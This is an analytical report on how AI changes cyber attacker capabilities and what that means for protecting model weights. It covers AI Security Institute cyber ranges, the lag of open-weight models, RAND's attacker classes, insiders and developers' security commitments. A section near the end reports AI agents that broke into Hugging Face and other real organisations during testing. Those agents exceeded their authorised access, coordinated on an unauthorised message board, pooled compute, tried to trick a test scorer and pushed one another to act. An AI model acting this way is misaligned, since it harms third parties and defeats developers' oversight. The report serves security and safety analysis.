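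Zero Energy is much harder, because AISI gave it strong security controls and didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an OC1 attacker.

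The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, that no human or AI team responded to alerts, and that a configuration mistake let the models skip part of the intended route. AISI had also reported in July that it found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a success on a range doesn't always reflect the skill its designers meant to test.

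In other respects, the result looks too low. AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and a person steering the model might do better. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's security agency, warned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. It also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

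AISI also measures the length of the tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends and solved nearly all the longest tasks, so AISI could not measure their limit. Meserole, whose organisation's members build the models, told Congress that these models were on trend, but he was comparing them with forecasts for software engineering tests and with earlier discoveries of vulnerabilities.

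### How soon anyone can have them

Safeguards and access controls limit most attackers' use of the strongest closed models, but attackers can run open-weight models without these restrictions. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from its tests of separate skills and the seven-month figure from its cyber ranges.

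A later estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models on cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index that combines several tests. The two estimates use different measures, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, solved The Last Ones about three months after AISI first reported a solution by a closed model, but in only one of ten runs. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed the model jointly with AISI and found a bigger gap in writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's code engine, the best closed models gained full control using 20 of them on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

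AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If a lag of six to seven months also applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model would match Astra by around the spring of 2027. AISI cautions that past lags don't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the latest jumps.

### Novices, middle-tier groups or experts

The dispute over which attackers gain most from AI is partly about what to count. As an invented example, suppose AI changes the number of successful intrusions three attackers make in a year as follows.

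| Attacker | Without AI | With AI | Multiple | Extra intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Criminal gang | 20 | 80 | 4 | 60 |
| State unit | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 100 |

The novice has the largest proportional gain, but the state unit gains the most extra intrusions. SaferAI reports multiples, so its method tends to show larger gains for attackers who started with little. A government worried about total harm would look at the last column and at the number of attackers of each kind.

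AI may help novices most because it gives them expertise that experts already have. AISI found that models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to tasks that usually need ten years' experience in 2025. SaferAI's phishing result also supports the view that novices gain most, as does the shift towards live operations among Anthropic's less skilled users. But novices can't tell when a model is wrong, which is why the attacker behind the firewall campaign had to abandon well-protected targets.

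The security company CrowdStrike judges that moderately resourced groups are "highly likely to benefit the most" from AI, according to CSIS, with the ransomware gang Akira and North Korea as examples. The reasoning is that these groups know enough to check and use a model's output but have lacked the people to work quickly on many targets at once. Strong states already had the people, so AI has mostly refined what they do. For instance, CrowdStrike found that a Russian group's malware with built-in AI was not meaningfully more effective.

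This explanation fits the breach of nine Mexican agencies better than the novice view does, since the operator seems to have been capable already. But it is a company's judgement, reported in an essay by a former CSIS intern, and isn't based on a measured comparison of different groups' gains. CSIS also cites an 89 per cent rise in attacks by AI-using adversaries between 2024 and 2025, but that figure doesn't show which of them gained. SaferAI's results don't show that mid-level attackers gain most either, since its OC3 scenarios include both a rise and a fall for the same kind of crime.

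Experts might gain most if the hard part of an AI-assisted attack is directing the model well. They know which targets matter, can build the structure that keeps a model working, and notice when it goes wrong. GTG-1002 is the best example, and the slight positive correlation between skill and risk in Anthropic's data also supports this view. SaferAI's OC5 result is evidence against it, but weak evidence because of the averaging problem. Strong attackers are also the least likely to get caught, so their gains may be larger than reported.

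The middle-tier view seems the most plausible for 2025 models, because its central assumption, that a person must check the model's work, was true then. Zero Energy weakens that assumption, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra tested their own ideas and built and repaired their own tools without anyone checking them. If later models do this reliably against defended networks, novices would have less need to spot mistakes, and their gains would depend more on whether they can get such a model without its safeguards.

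A controlled trial could replace much of this inference. Researchers could recruit novices, working professionals and elite specialists, give a randomly chosen half of each group an AI model, and have everyone attack the same range with defenders present. They would report both the ratio and the difference between success rates with and without the model. Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure how much the Zero Energy models could help a human attacker, but its ranges would suit such a trial. The SaferAI team points out that these studies are expensive and nobody can realistically run one on OC5 espionage, so estimates for the strongest attackers will still depend on expert judgement.

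## Which state capabilities does AI assistance not spread?

RAND counted, but didn't list, eight routes to a model's weights that were probably infeasible for OC1–OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Nine routes fit that description in RAND's published scores. One of them, military takeover, scores above 1 only for OC5, so RAND may have counted only the routes open to both OC4 and OC5.

All nine routes score 1 for the three weaker classes. The last column below is an interpretation of what each route mainly needs and is not from RAND's table.

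| Route | OC4 | OC5 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a building's access controls | 3 | 5 | Trained people on site |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the developer | 3 | 5 | A suitable person and a cover story |
| Organisational leverage | 3 | 5 | Influence over the developer, for example as an investor |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 | Armed people prepared to fight |
| Defeating hardware's physical protection | 2 | 3 | The hardware itself and a laboratory |
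| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 | Usually, equipment near the target |
| Model extraction (reconstructing a model by querying it) | 2 | 3 | Mathematics and access to the model |
| Planting flaws in security products or standards | 2 | 2 | Influence over a manufacturer or a standard |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 | An army |

"Infeasible" is a little strong, because a score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success. States don't always score high either. Even a top-priority state operation has only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of planting a flaw in a security product.

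RAND marked seven of the 38 routes with an asterisk because it thought their nature could change very rapidly. Model extraction is the only one of the nine that it marked. The other eight mostly require people in particular places or power over particular organisations, which an attacker can't get from a chatbot.

### What software labour can't replace

**Human sources.** Non-state groups can also recruit employees, and RAND gives bribery and extortion a 4 for both OC3 and OC4. But a state can also run a source for years and protect them if things go wrong. George Blake, a British intelligence officer, spied for the Soviet Union in the 1950s, escaped from a British prison in 1966 and was given a home in Moscow for the rest of his life. A model can help a criminal draft an approach to a possible source, but it can't provide a country where that source would be safe.

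AI assistance does not spread physical access or force. A model can help plan a burglary, but a person has to carry it out. The Soviet officers who altered typewriters in US diplomatic buildings had to handle the machines. Criminals can hire burglars, and RAND scores direct physical access to sensitive systems at 3 for OC3, so states' advantage here is largest at heavily guarded sites.

**Interception.** Listening to a telephone network requires control of its cables or exchanges, or the cooperation of the company that runs them. In the mid-1950s the CIA and MI6 dug a tunnel under Berlin to tap Soviet military telephone lines. AI can transcribe and sort calls, but only after someone has intercepted them. RAND scores eavesdropping and wiretaps at 2 for OC3 and 5 for OC5, so they narrowly miss the list of nine.

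**Interference with products.** RAND considers it extremely difficult to plant a flaw in widely used infrastructure without significant influence over standards or technology. Only a few states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies have that influence, so "state capability" is a loose label here. From 1970 to 2018 the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, at first jointly with West German intelligence. The Swiss company sold weakened cipher machines to governments around the world. Writing better code wouldn't have given a criminal gang those customers. Gangs can more easily tamper with software their victims already use, which RAND scores at 4 for OC3.

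AI assistance doesn't give attackers the legal protection that a state can give its own hackers. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none is known to have stood trial. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploit components to a Russian broker, went to prison. Criminals whose governments tolerate them have some of the same protection as the officers.

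States can also gain capabilities through law. According to RAND, China requires people who find zero-days to report them to the state before telling the vendor. A private attacker with a good AI model can search for flaws but can't legally require other researchers to hand over what they find.

AI assistance couldn't shorten the lead that a state has built up over decades through cable taps and long-serving agents. Some of a leading state's advantage consists of ideas, though, and a model that is good at mathematics could shorten that part of the lead. For example, academics published a powerful method of attacking ciphers in the late 1980s, but it later emerged that IBM had discovered it by 1974 and that the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it by then.

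AI assistance does not give criminal gangs the patience of state hacking groups. RAND says most such state groups remain undetected for years. Chinese groups, for example, acquired an NSA exploit and used it for at least four years before anyone discovered the vulnerability. AI does make waiting less work, since one operator with several agents could monitor many quiet intrusions. But a gang has to make money from what it steals, and most ways of doing so alert the victim, whereas an intelligence officer draws a salary and can leave a foothold unused for years.

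### Where AI erodes the list

RAND treats access to many zero-days as almost exclusive to states. It gives OC3 a 4 for the ability to find an individual zero-day, but only a 2 for direct access to zero-days at scale. RAND says protecting against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from protecting against one with 50, because many defences that stop the first attacker fail against the second.

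A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a given zero-day has a 10 per cent chance of defeating a given layer of security, the layers are independent, and the attacker must defeat every layer to get in.

| Zero-days held | Chance against two layers (SL3) | Chance against four layers (SL4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 51% | 27% |
| 50 | 99% | 98% |

The group with student members may have found about a dozen zero-days in a month. An attacker with that many would be in the middle row, where two layers are already inadequate. If criminal gangs routinely had that many, RAND's reason for requiring four layers at SL4 would also apply at SL3.

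States would keep some advantage even if gangs could find flaws with widely available AI. Those flaws may be short-lived, like d'Antoine's half-days. A state that also receives flaws from researchers, or finds them by methods nobody else has, can expect some of the flaws it holds to last longer.

AI also spreads some of the planning ability that once required a staff. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims and process stolen data. That gives a small group some of the range of skills of an OC4 team, which includes people from several professions. But someone must still carry out the plan, which the attacker behind the firewall campaign often couldn't do.

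AI-assisted impersonation weakens the barrier to one of the nine routes, candidate placement. In its 2025 threat report, Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, although some could hardly have done the work themselves. They worked for a state, mainly to earn it money, but a gang could copy most of the method. RAND's score of 1 for candidate placement by OC3 attackers therefore looks too low for any employer that hires people it never meets. A developer can restore much of the barrier by vetting staff in person and letting them near the weights only on site.

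States were never the only actors able to use human sources to obtain know-how. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats to algorithmic insights as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5, so AI impersonation adds to a threat that amateurs already posed.

The commercial market also spreads capabilities. RAND cites NSO Group, a private company whose clients could run malicious software on any iPhone for years. The NCSC expects such companies to build AI into their products. Their customers are mostly governments, so the states most likely to benefit are those with little expertise of their own.

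Small states with few good programmers may gain more from AI than any other kind of attacker. Their security services already have legal cover, armed officers and control of the national telephone network, and AI supplies the programming skill they lack. Nobody has measured this effect, so the claim is an inference from the resources involved, but it fits the NCSC's view that AI tools will spread intrusion capability to a wider range of "state and non-state actors".

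### The case that AI widens the states' lead

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's "full potential" in advanced operations. Those states have the money, training data and expertise. The NCSC expected most other groups to adapt commercial or open models. Novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists would improve "from a low base".

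States have several advantages that could make this true:

- **Computing power and staff.** AISI's finding of diminishing returns means that extra computing power alone buys a modest improvement in each attempt. But a state also has people to check the results. If a model produces 1,000 possible flaws and each takes an hour to check, one expert needs 25 working weeks. Fifty experts need two and a half days.
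- **Data.** An intelligence service has years of intercepted messages and stolen records for a model to search. RAND describes the theft from the US Office of Personnel Management as the largest breach of federal data in American history. Whoever holds such files can use AI to look for people worth approaching.
- **Targets.** A state knows which organisations matter to it and may already have access to some of them, so it can put new tools to work at once.
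- **Restricted models.** Developers offer some of their strongest models only to selected customers, and a government may be one of them. It can also build its own model or put pressure on a company at home. Open-weight models have recently trailed by several months, so any single lead is short, but it returns with each new generation of restricted models.

These advantages matter most when an attack needs something besides software. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI raises a gang's chance of getting through a target's software defences from 20 to 80 per cent, and a state's from 60 to 90 per cent. Some targets also require a physical or human foothold, which the gang can get 5 per cent of the time and the state 50 per cent, with or without AI.

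| Target | Gang, before and after AI | State, before and after AI | State's lead, before and after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software defences only | 20% → 80% | 60% → 90% | 40 points → 10 points |
| Software defences and a foothold | 1% → 4% | 30% → 45% | 29 points → 41 points |

The same improvement in AI narrows the gap at one target and widens it at the other. The gang's chance against the second target can't exceed 5 per cent, however good its software becomes. An organisation can therefore limit how much AI helps a gang by making a foothold necessary, for example by keeping its weights on an isolated network.

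The foothold matters only if an attacker actually needs it to steal the weights. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere, and that a thief can steal the weights if the developer leaves a less secure copy. One forgotten copy on an ordinary server moves the developer from the second row to the first.

Parts of the NCSC's assessment are out of date. It tied better zero-day discovery to skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own, but the student group seems to have done it with a commercial model. The NCSC also thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardest range makes that less certain, although the range had no defenders. Neither development gives criminals a state's staff, files or foreign agents, so they weaken the argument about footholds less than the argument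 about software skill.

The NCSC, which expected leading states to gain most from AI, judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would spread to more attackers. It was less confident that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. It called this a "realistic possibility", which means a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use.

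### The Five Eyes statement

Official warnings had become more urgent by June 2026, when the heads of six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US wrote in the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and increases the speed and complexity of attacks. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date just as fast, which applies to the NCSC's assessment of thirteen months earlier.

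*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026) seems mainly concerned with software flaws. It attributes the change in risk to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale". The joint statement doesn't distinguish states from other attackers, so it can't show which attackers gain most. It is addressed to executives and gives no evidence or probabilities. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to organisations across Canada.

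The agencies recommend cutting unnecessary connections, installing fixes faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting who has access and preparing for breaches. These measures are sensible against the capabilities that AI is spreading, but they would do little to stop an armed break-in or a flaw planted in a product before delivery. Most organisations don't need to plan for either.

A frontier AI developer may have to defend itself against a state, and it can't easily find out how well it would do. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate advanced state techniques. AI will probably make those testers better at finding software flaws,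 but it won't give them a government's agents or the authority to tap a telephone network. A developer that passes a commercial test therefore still won't know how it would fare against a state that uses those resources.

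## Where do insiders and autonomous AI agents fit on a scale of resources?

A researcher with permission to work on a developer's model weights needs very little money, staff or equipment to steal them. RAND's scale mostly measures those resources, so it has to treat insiders as an exception. AI agents that break into systems without anyone's orders are a newer problem, because they fit none of the actor types the scales use as examples.

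### Why insiders are in OC3

RAND puts an insider, such as a senior member of the research team, in OC3 with ten-person criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the defenses overlap only in part.

The grouping has practical advantages. RAND notes that precautions against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. It advises a developer at SL3 to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or abilities, whether because they work there, hold zero-days or have studied the system longer than its builders.

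But the rest of the scale ranks attackers by what they can do, not by the cost of defending against them. OC3 as a whole still follows RAND's rule that each class includes the capacities of those below it, since its gangs can do everything an OC2 hacker can. An OC3 insider, such as a disgruntled research scientist, may know much less about breaking into computers than that hacker does. A defender who knows only that an attacker is OC3 therefore can't tell whether to expect ten professionals with no login or one amateur whose login gives extensive access.

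Taken literally, the cumulative rule also implies that every OC4 operation has an insider's access. Real intelligence services have to work to get that access, and RAND's experts gave OC4 only a middling score for placing a candidate in a job. The error is harmless because it makes SL4 more cautious.

The effect on SL2 is more serious. RAND leaves insiders out of that level's threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system there. A small company that chooses SL2 because it expects only opportunistic hackers gets little protection against its own staff, the only group of potential attackers every company has. To get that protection from RAND's levels, it has to adopt SL3, including the defences against ten-person gangs.

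AI may also undermine the reason for grouping small gangs with dishonest researchers, which is that stopping either takes comparable investment. If AI makes the gangs stronger, stopping them will cost more, while stopping a dishonest researcher may cost the same as before.

### Access as a separate dimension

A scale could instead grade access separately from resources, so that any attacker could have any level of access. The US design basis threat for nuclear plants does this in a simple way, by treating inside help as possible in any kind of attack.

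In this invented example, three barriers protect a set of weights. An employee's login gets an attacker past one of them, and permission to work with the weights gets an attacker past two. An amateur has a 5 per cent chance of defeating each remaining barrier, an OC2 professional 20 per cent and an OC3 gang 50 per cent.

| Attacker's skill | No access | Employee's login | Permission to work with the weights |
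|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0.01% | 0.25% | 5% |
| OC2 professional | 0.8% | 4% | 20% |
| OC3 gang | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

The amateur with permission is more dangerous than the professional without it, but less dangerous than the gang without it. A gang that has recruited someone with permission is the most dangerous. RAND would put the amateur with permission and both gangs in OC3, although their chances in this example range from 5 to 50 per cent.

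Grading access separately also draws attention to how many people can access the weights, which the defender controls. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about what that number should be, and some insisted on the low tens. Suppose each authorised person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting theft in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 63 per cent with 1,000 authorised people and about 3 per cent with 30, even though the insiders are OC3 in both cases.

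How much each person can access also matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer will struggle to detect an employee planted by a state. At their fourth level of protection for research know-how, the main structural defence is to divide the know-how so that this employee can learn only one part of it, even if the developer has not identified them.

The drawback of grading access separately is that access can change during an attack, so the grade would have to describe the access an attacker has at the start. A gang may start outside and bribe an engineer in the second month, which RAND already covers by scoring bribery as a route of attack. Three grades of access would also turn five classes into fifteen combinations, which many developers would find too many to plan for. They could still write a requirement such as "stop an OC3 operation that begins with one ordinary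 employee's login", which is more exact than "OC3" and only a little longer.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face could say early on that an "agentic attacker" had carried out many thousands of actions, but not which model was behind it. The agents were OpenAI's, and the company had been testing their hacking ability.

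AI agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), puts the number that communicated on an unauthorised message board at roughly 1,200. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

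The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of those runs. Because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

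### What such an attacker has

An AI agent has only the resources its developer provides, mostly computing time. In one of Anthropic's runs, the model needed a phone number, tried several ways to get the money for one, and failed. Judged by money alone, the model would fall below the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker.

Budgets are harder to define when agents cooperate. OpenAI found that its agents pooled computing power from runs that were supposed to be separate. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agent that started the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. If each of the 700 attacking agents used as much computing as one of the $85 runs on AISI's cyber ranges, the attack cost about $60,000, which is more than OC2's budget and well within OC3's. This rough guess may be too low, since OpenAI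 says that agents using unusually large amounts of computing drove the incident. A cap on each agent's spending would not have revealed the total.

Skill varied a great deal between the incidents, so the label "AI agent" is no better a guide to skill than "criminal". OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, which would put them at least in the Defense Science Board's Tier III. Wijk and colleagues think the agents as a group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with a long time to work. Anthropic's models got in with basic techniques.

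Intent is the hardest of the three to grade. Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack, according to their recorded reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues nevertheless found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined anyway, partly to help other agents.

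An agent can also get its goal from another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its next action would harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted a message approving the action and setting a six-minute deadline.

Investigators disagreed somewhat about the agents' motive, even though they could read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about the scorer than about stealing answers. Most victims would have no record of the agents' reasoning and would have to guess the motive.

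Anthropic saw no evidence that its models had pursued goals of their own. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not pursue the goals its developer intends. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it was also arranging for METR to review the evidence. The details are mixed, since the oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that the system was real, while the newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

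### Levels on RAND's and NIST's scales

The grades below are estimates based on the two scales' definitions.

| Agents | Effect | RAND class | NIST capability | NIST targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Commands run on dozens of servers, one fully controlled | OC3 | High | Moderate or High |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Logins and several hundred rows of one company's data | OC1 or OC2 | Low or Moderate | Low or Moderate |
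| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | A malicious program that ran on 15 systems | OC2 | Moderate | Very Low |
| An internal Anthropic test model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | OC1 | Low | Very Low |

The number of agents is a poor basis for assigning them a RAND class, because they often duplicated or obstructed each other's work. If all 700 had worked for a full day, they would have put in 16,800 hours, about twice the labour of ten professionals over five months. What they achieved is a better guide. Using previously unknown flaws to get that far into Hugging Face was probably beyond one capable professional with a few weeks, but within reach of ten with several months. The definition of OC3 doesn't require the ten to be human, so the agents fit it without a new category.

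Under NIST's guide, an assessor must first choose a category of threat. The assessor could enter 700 cooperating agents as a group, or could follow Anthropic's description and record an operational failure. NIST grades failures only by their range of effects, so the second choice would leave the agents' capabilities out of the register. Treating the agents as an adversary is safer because, unlike a faulty machine, they can look for another way in when their first attempt fails.

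The table's capability grades may also be too low for Anthropic's models. RAND grades operations, so the use of basic techniques counts toward the grade. NIST grades the adversary, and an assessor who knew that the related Mythos Preview had completed AISI's cyber ranges would probably rate Mythos 5 as High, regardless of the techniques it used in this run.

All four cases probably score Low for intent, because the agents were seeking information and were not trying to damage their victims. Greenblatt adds that OpenAI's agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. An organization that used the lowest of the three NIST scores as an overall grade would therefore rate the Hugging Face attackers Low.

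Mythos 5 did harm despite its low intent and targeting. One of the 15 systems that ran its program belonged to a security company, and the model used logins stolen from the company to get further into its systems. Anthropic says the model did not know the company existed when it published the program. A company that plans its security around who might want to attack it would not have anticipated this attacker.

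### AI models as a form of insider

In their March 2026 draft of a standard for RAND's top security level, Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised AI models as "a distinct form of insider threat". These models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states also cover much of this threat, and they leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later revisions.

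The best reason to label AI agents insiders is that developers give them accounts, computing power and internal code, much as they do their staff. The standard's main use case is a company close to automating AI research completely, where models would need most of the access that researchers have today. In the week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters, which showed how this access could go wrong inside a company as well as outside it. The label also lets security teams start with the staff and procedures they already have for insiders.

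The comparison with insiders does not hold for skill, however. RAND puts insiders in OC3 on the assumption that they have much less expertise than a gang. A model that can find new flaws and also has a researcher's permissions combines expertise with access, like the gang with a recruit in the worked example, so treating it as one of RAND's insiders would underrate it.

Agents can also join an attack in greater numbers than employees would, because many agents are copies of one model, whereas employees mostly decide for themselves whether to steal. Greenblatt estimates that a single internal model was responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also under test, accounted for only about 5 per cent. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined the attack, a far higher share than an employer would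 expect among staff who heard of a theft. That rate does not apply to all the agents under test, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never used the board.

Thirty authorised people acting independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving, give a 3 per cent chance of at least one attempt. Thirty copies of one AI model that always acted alike would give only a 0.1 per cent chance, but all thirty would act at once. Real agents are somewhere in between, because their tasks differ and they can influence each other. A defence that relies on one colleague noticing another's misconduct is much weaker if both are copies of the same model.

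Much of the usual protection against insiders also depends on a person's history and prospects. An employer can call a candidate's references, and an employee has a career and liberty to lose, but neither safeguard applies to a model. But a developer can run a model through the same situation thousands of times and read much of its reasoning, which isn't possible with a human researcher.

A "compromised" model is harder to classify because someone else may be behind its behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an outsider who tampers with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. In that case, the outsider's resources should determine the class. They also describe an internal coding assistant that shows restricted research to an employee who isn't cleared for it. This leak may involve no attacker.

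Finally, the agents were insiders at OpenAI but outsiders to Hugging Face. The "insider" label is reasonable in a standard that protects a developer's own assets, but other companies can't use it to prepare for another developer's agents.

Thiergart and colleagues had a fair reason to postpone specific measures for models. Their first draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware, and measures for models may change quickly. But a developer that meets the draft is protected against its own models only where defences against spies also work on them. Until a later revision adds the missing measures, a developer that classes its models as insiders would do well to record each model's hacking skill, the number of copies running and the computing power those copies could pool, as well as what they can access.

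## Do security commitments that name attacker types still say what they mean?

When an AI developer promises to protect a model's weights, it can describe the expected thief by type, by one of RAND's levels or by resources. The commitments in force in late 2026 include all three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combine attacker types with RAND's levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the security controls the company requires for its more dangerous models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) summarises the company's practices for regulators in California and the EU.

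The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks each signatory to set a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. Only the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes the attacker in numbers.

| Document | Who might steal the weights | What the description relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | "Non-state attackers" | Type |
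| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Relatively small teams", then well-resourced and well-staffed attackers, then teams backed by "top-tier states" | Size and resources without figures, type, and RAND's SL4 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors"; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Type and RAND's levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "External and internal adversaries" | Position inside or outside the company |
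| OpenAI, May 2026 | Insiders, with no description of outsiders | Position |
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects | Type |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | The equivalent of 1,000 people with years to spend and up to $1 billion | Resources (OC5's figures) |

Anthropic has updated its policy three times since February. The version log (Anthropic, 2026) lists a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, but no other change to the attackers the policy covers.

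OpenAI's phrase covers everyone from a student to an army, so no change in attackers can make it false, but it also doesn't specify how strong an attacker an auditor should test against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes the security appendix for consisting mostly of general principles. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, but OpenAI sets no such baseline for the people who might steal the model.

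Mixing attacker types with security levels can also hide a disagreement. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against teams backed by top-tier states, and expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Google DeepMind also recommends SL4 for such models. But RAND's SL4 is for a leading state's standard operations, and a model that can automate AI research would probably attract a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues chose SL5 for the same kind of model. The phrase "top-tier states" fits both levels, so a reader who relied on it would miss the difference.

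People use an actor label even for the standard with figures when they describe it briefly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the project that produced the standard, gives the goal as withstanding "the most capable nation-state actors".

### Two readings of "non-state attackers"

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to evaluating whether its security made it "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". The clause was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 that month (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic has since replaced the clause, but Google DeepMind and the EU Code still rely on the non-state label.

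If a criminal gang uses AI to build up a dozen zero-days, a stockpile that RAND associated almost exclusively with states, the clause doesn't make clear whether the developer has to stop that gang.

**The commitment expands as the group's capabilities grow.** On this reading, "non-state attackers" means whoever fits the description today, so the developer must stop the gang. In the earlier zero-day example, two layers of security limit an attacker with two zero-days to a 4 per cent chance of success. Limiting a gang with a dozen zero-days to the same chance would take ten layers, more than the eight RAND requires at SL5. A real developer would probably isolate its network instead of adding layers, but the security it must provide could still grow much faster than its budget.

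If the promise covers gangs as they improve, the developer could also break it without changing anything. Strong protections take time to build, so the developer would have to prepare now for what gangs will be able to do in several years.

A regulator checking the growing promise can't rely on last year's audit, because it needs to know what the strongest non-state groups can do now. That takes intelligence many regulators lack. After a theft, the regulator also has to decide whether the thief was working for a state, which remains unclear for the hacking group with student members. The same theft of a model's weights by such a group would break the developer's promise if nobody had paid the group but not if a government had, so the developer would have a reason to blame a government.

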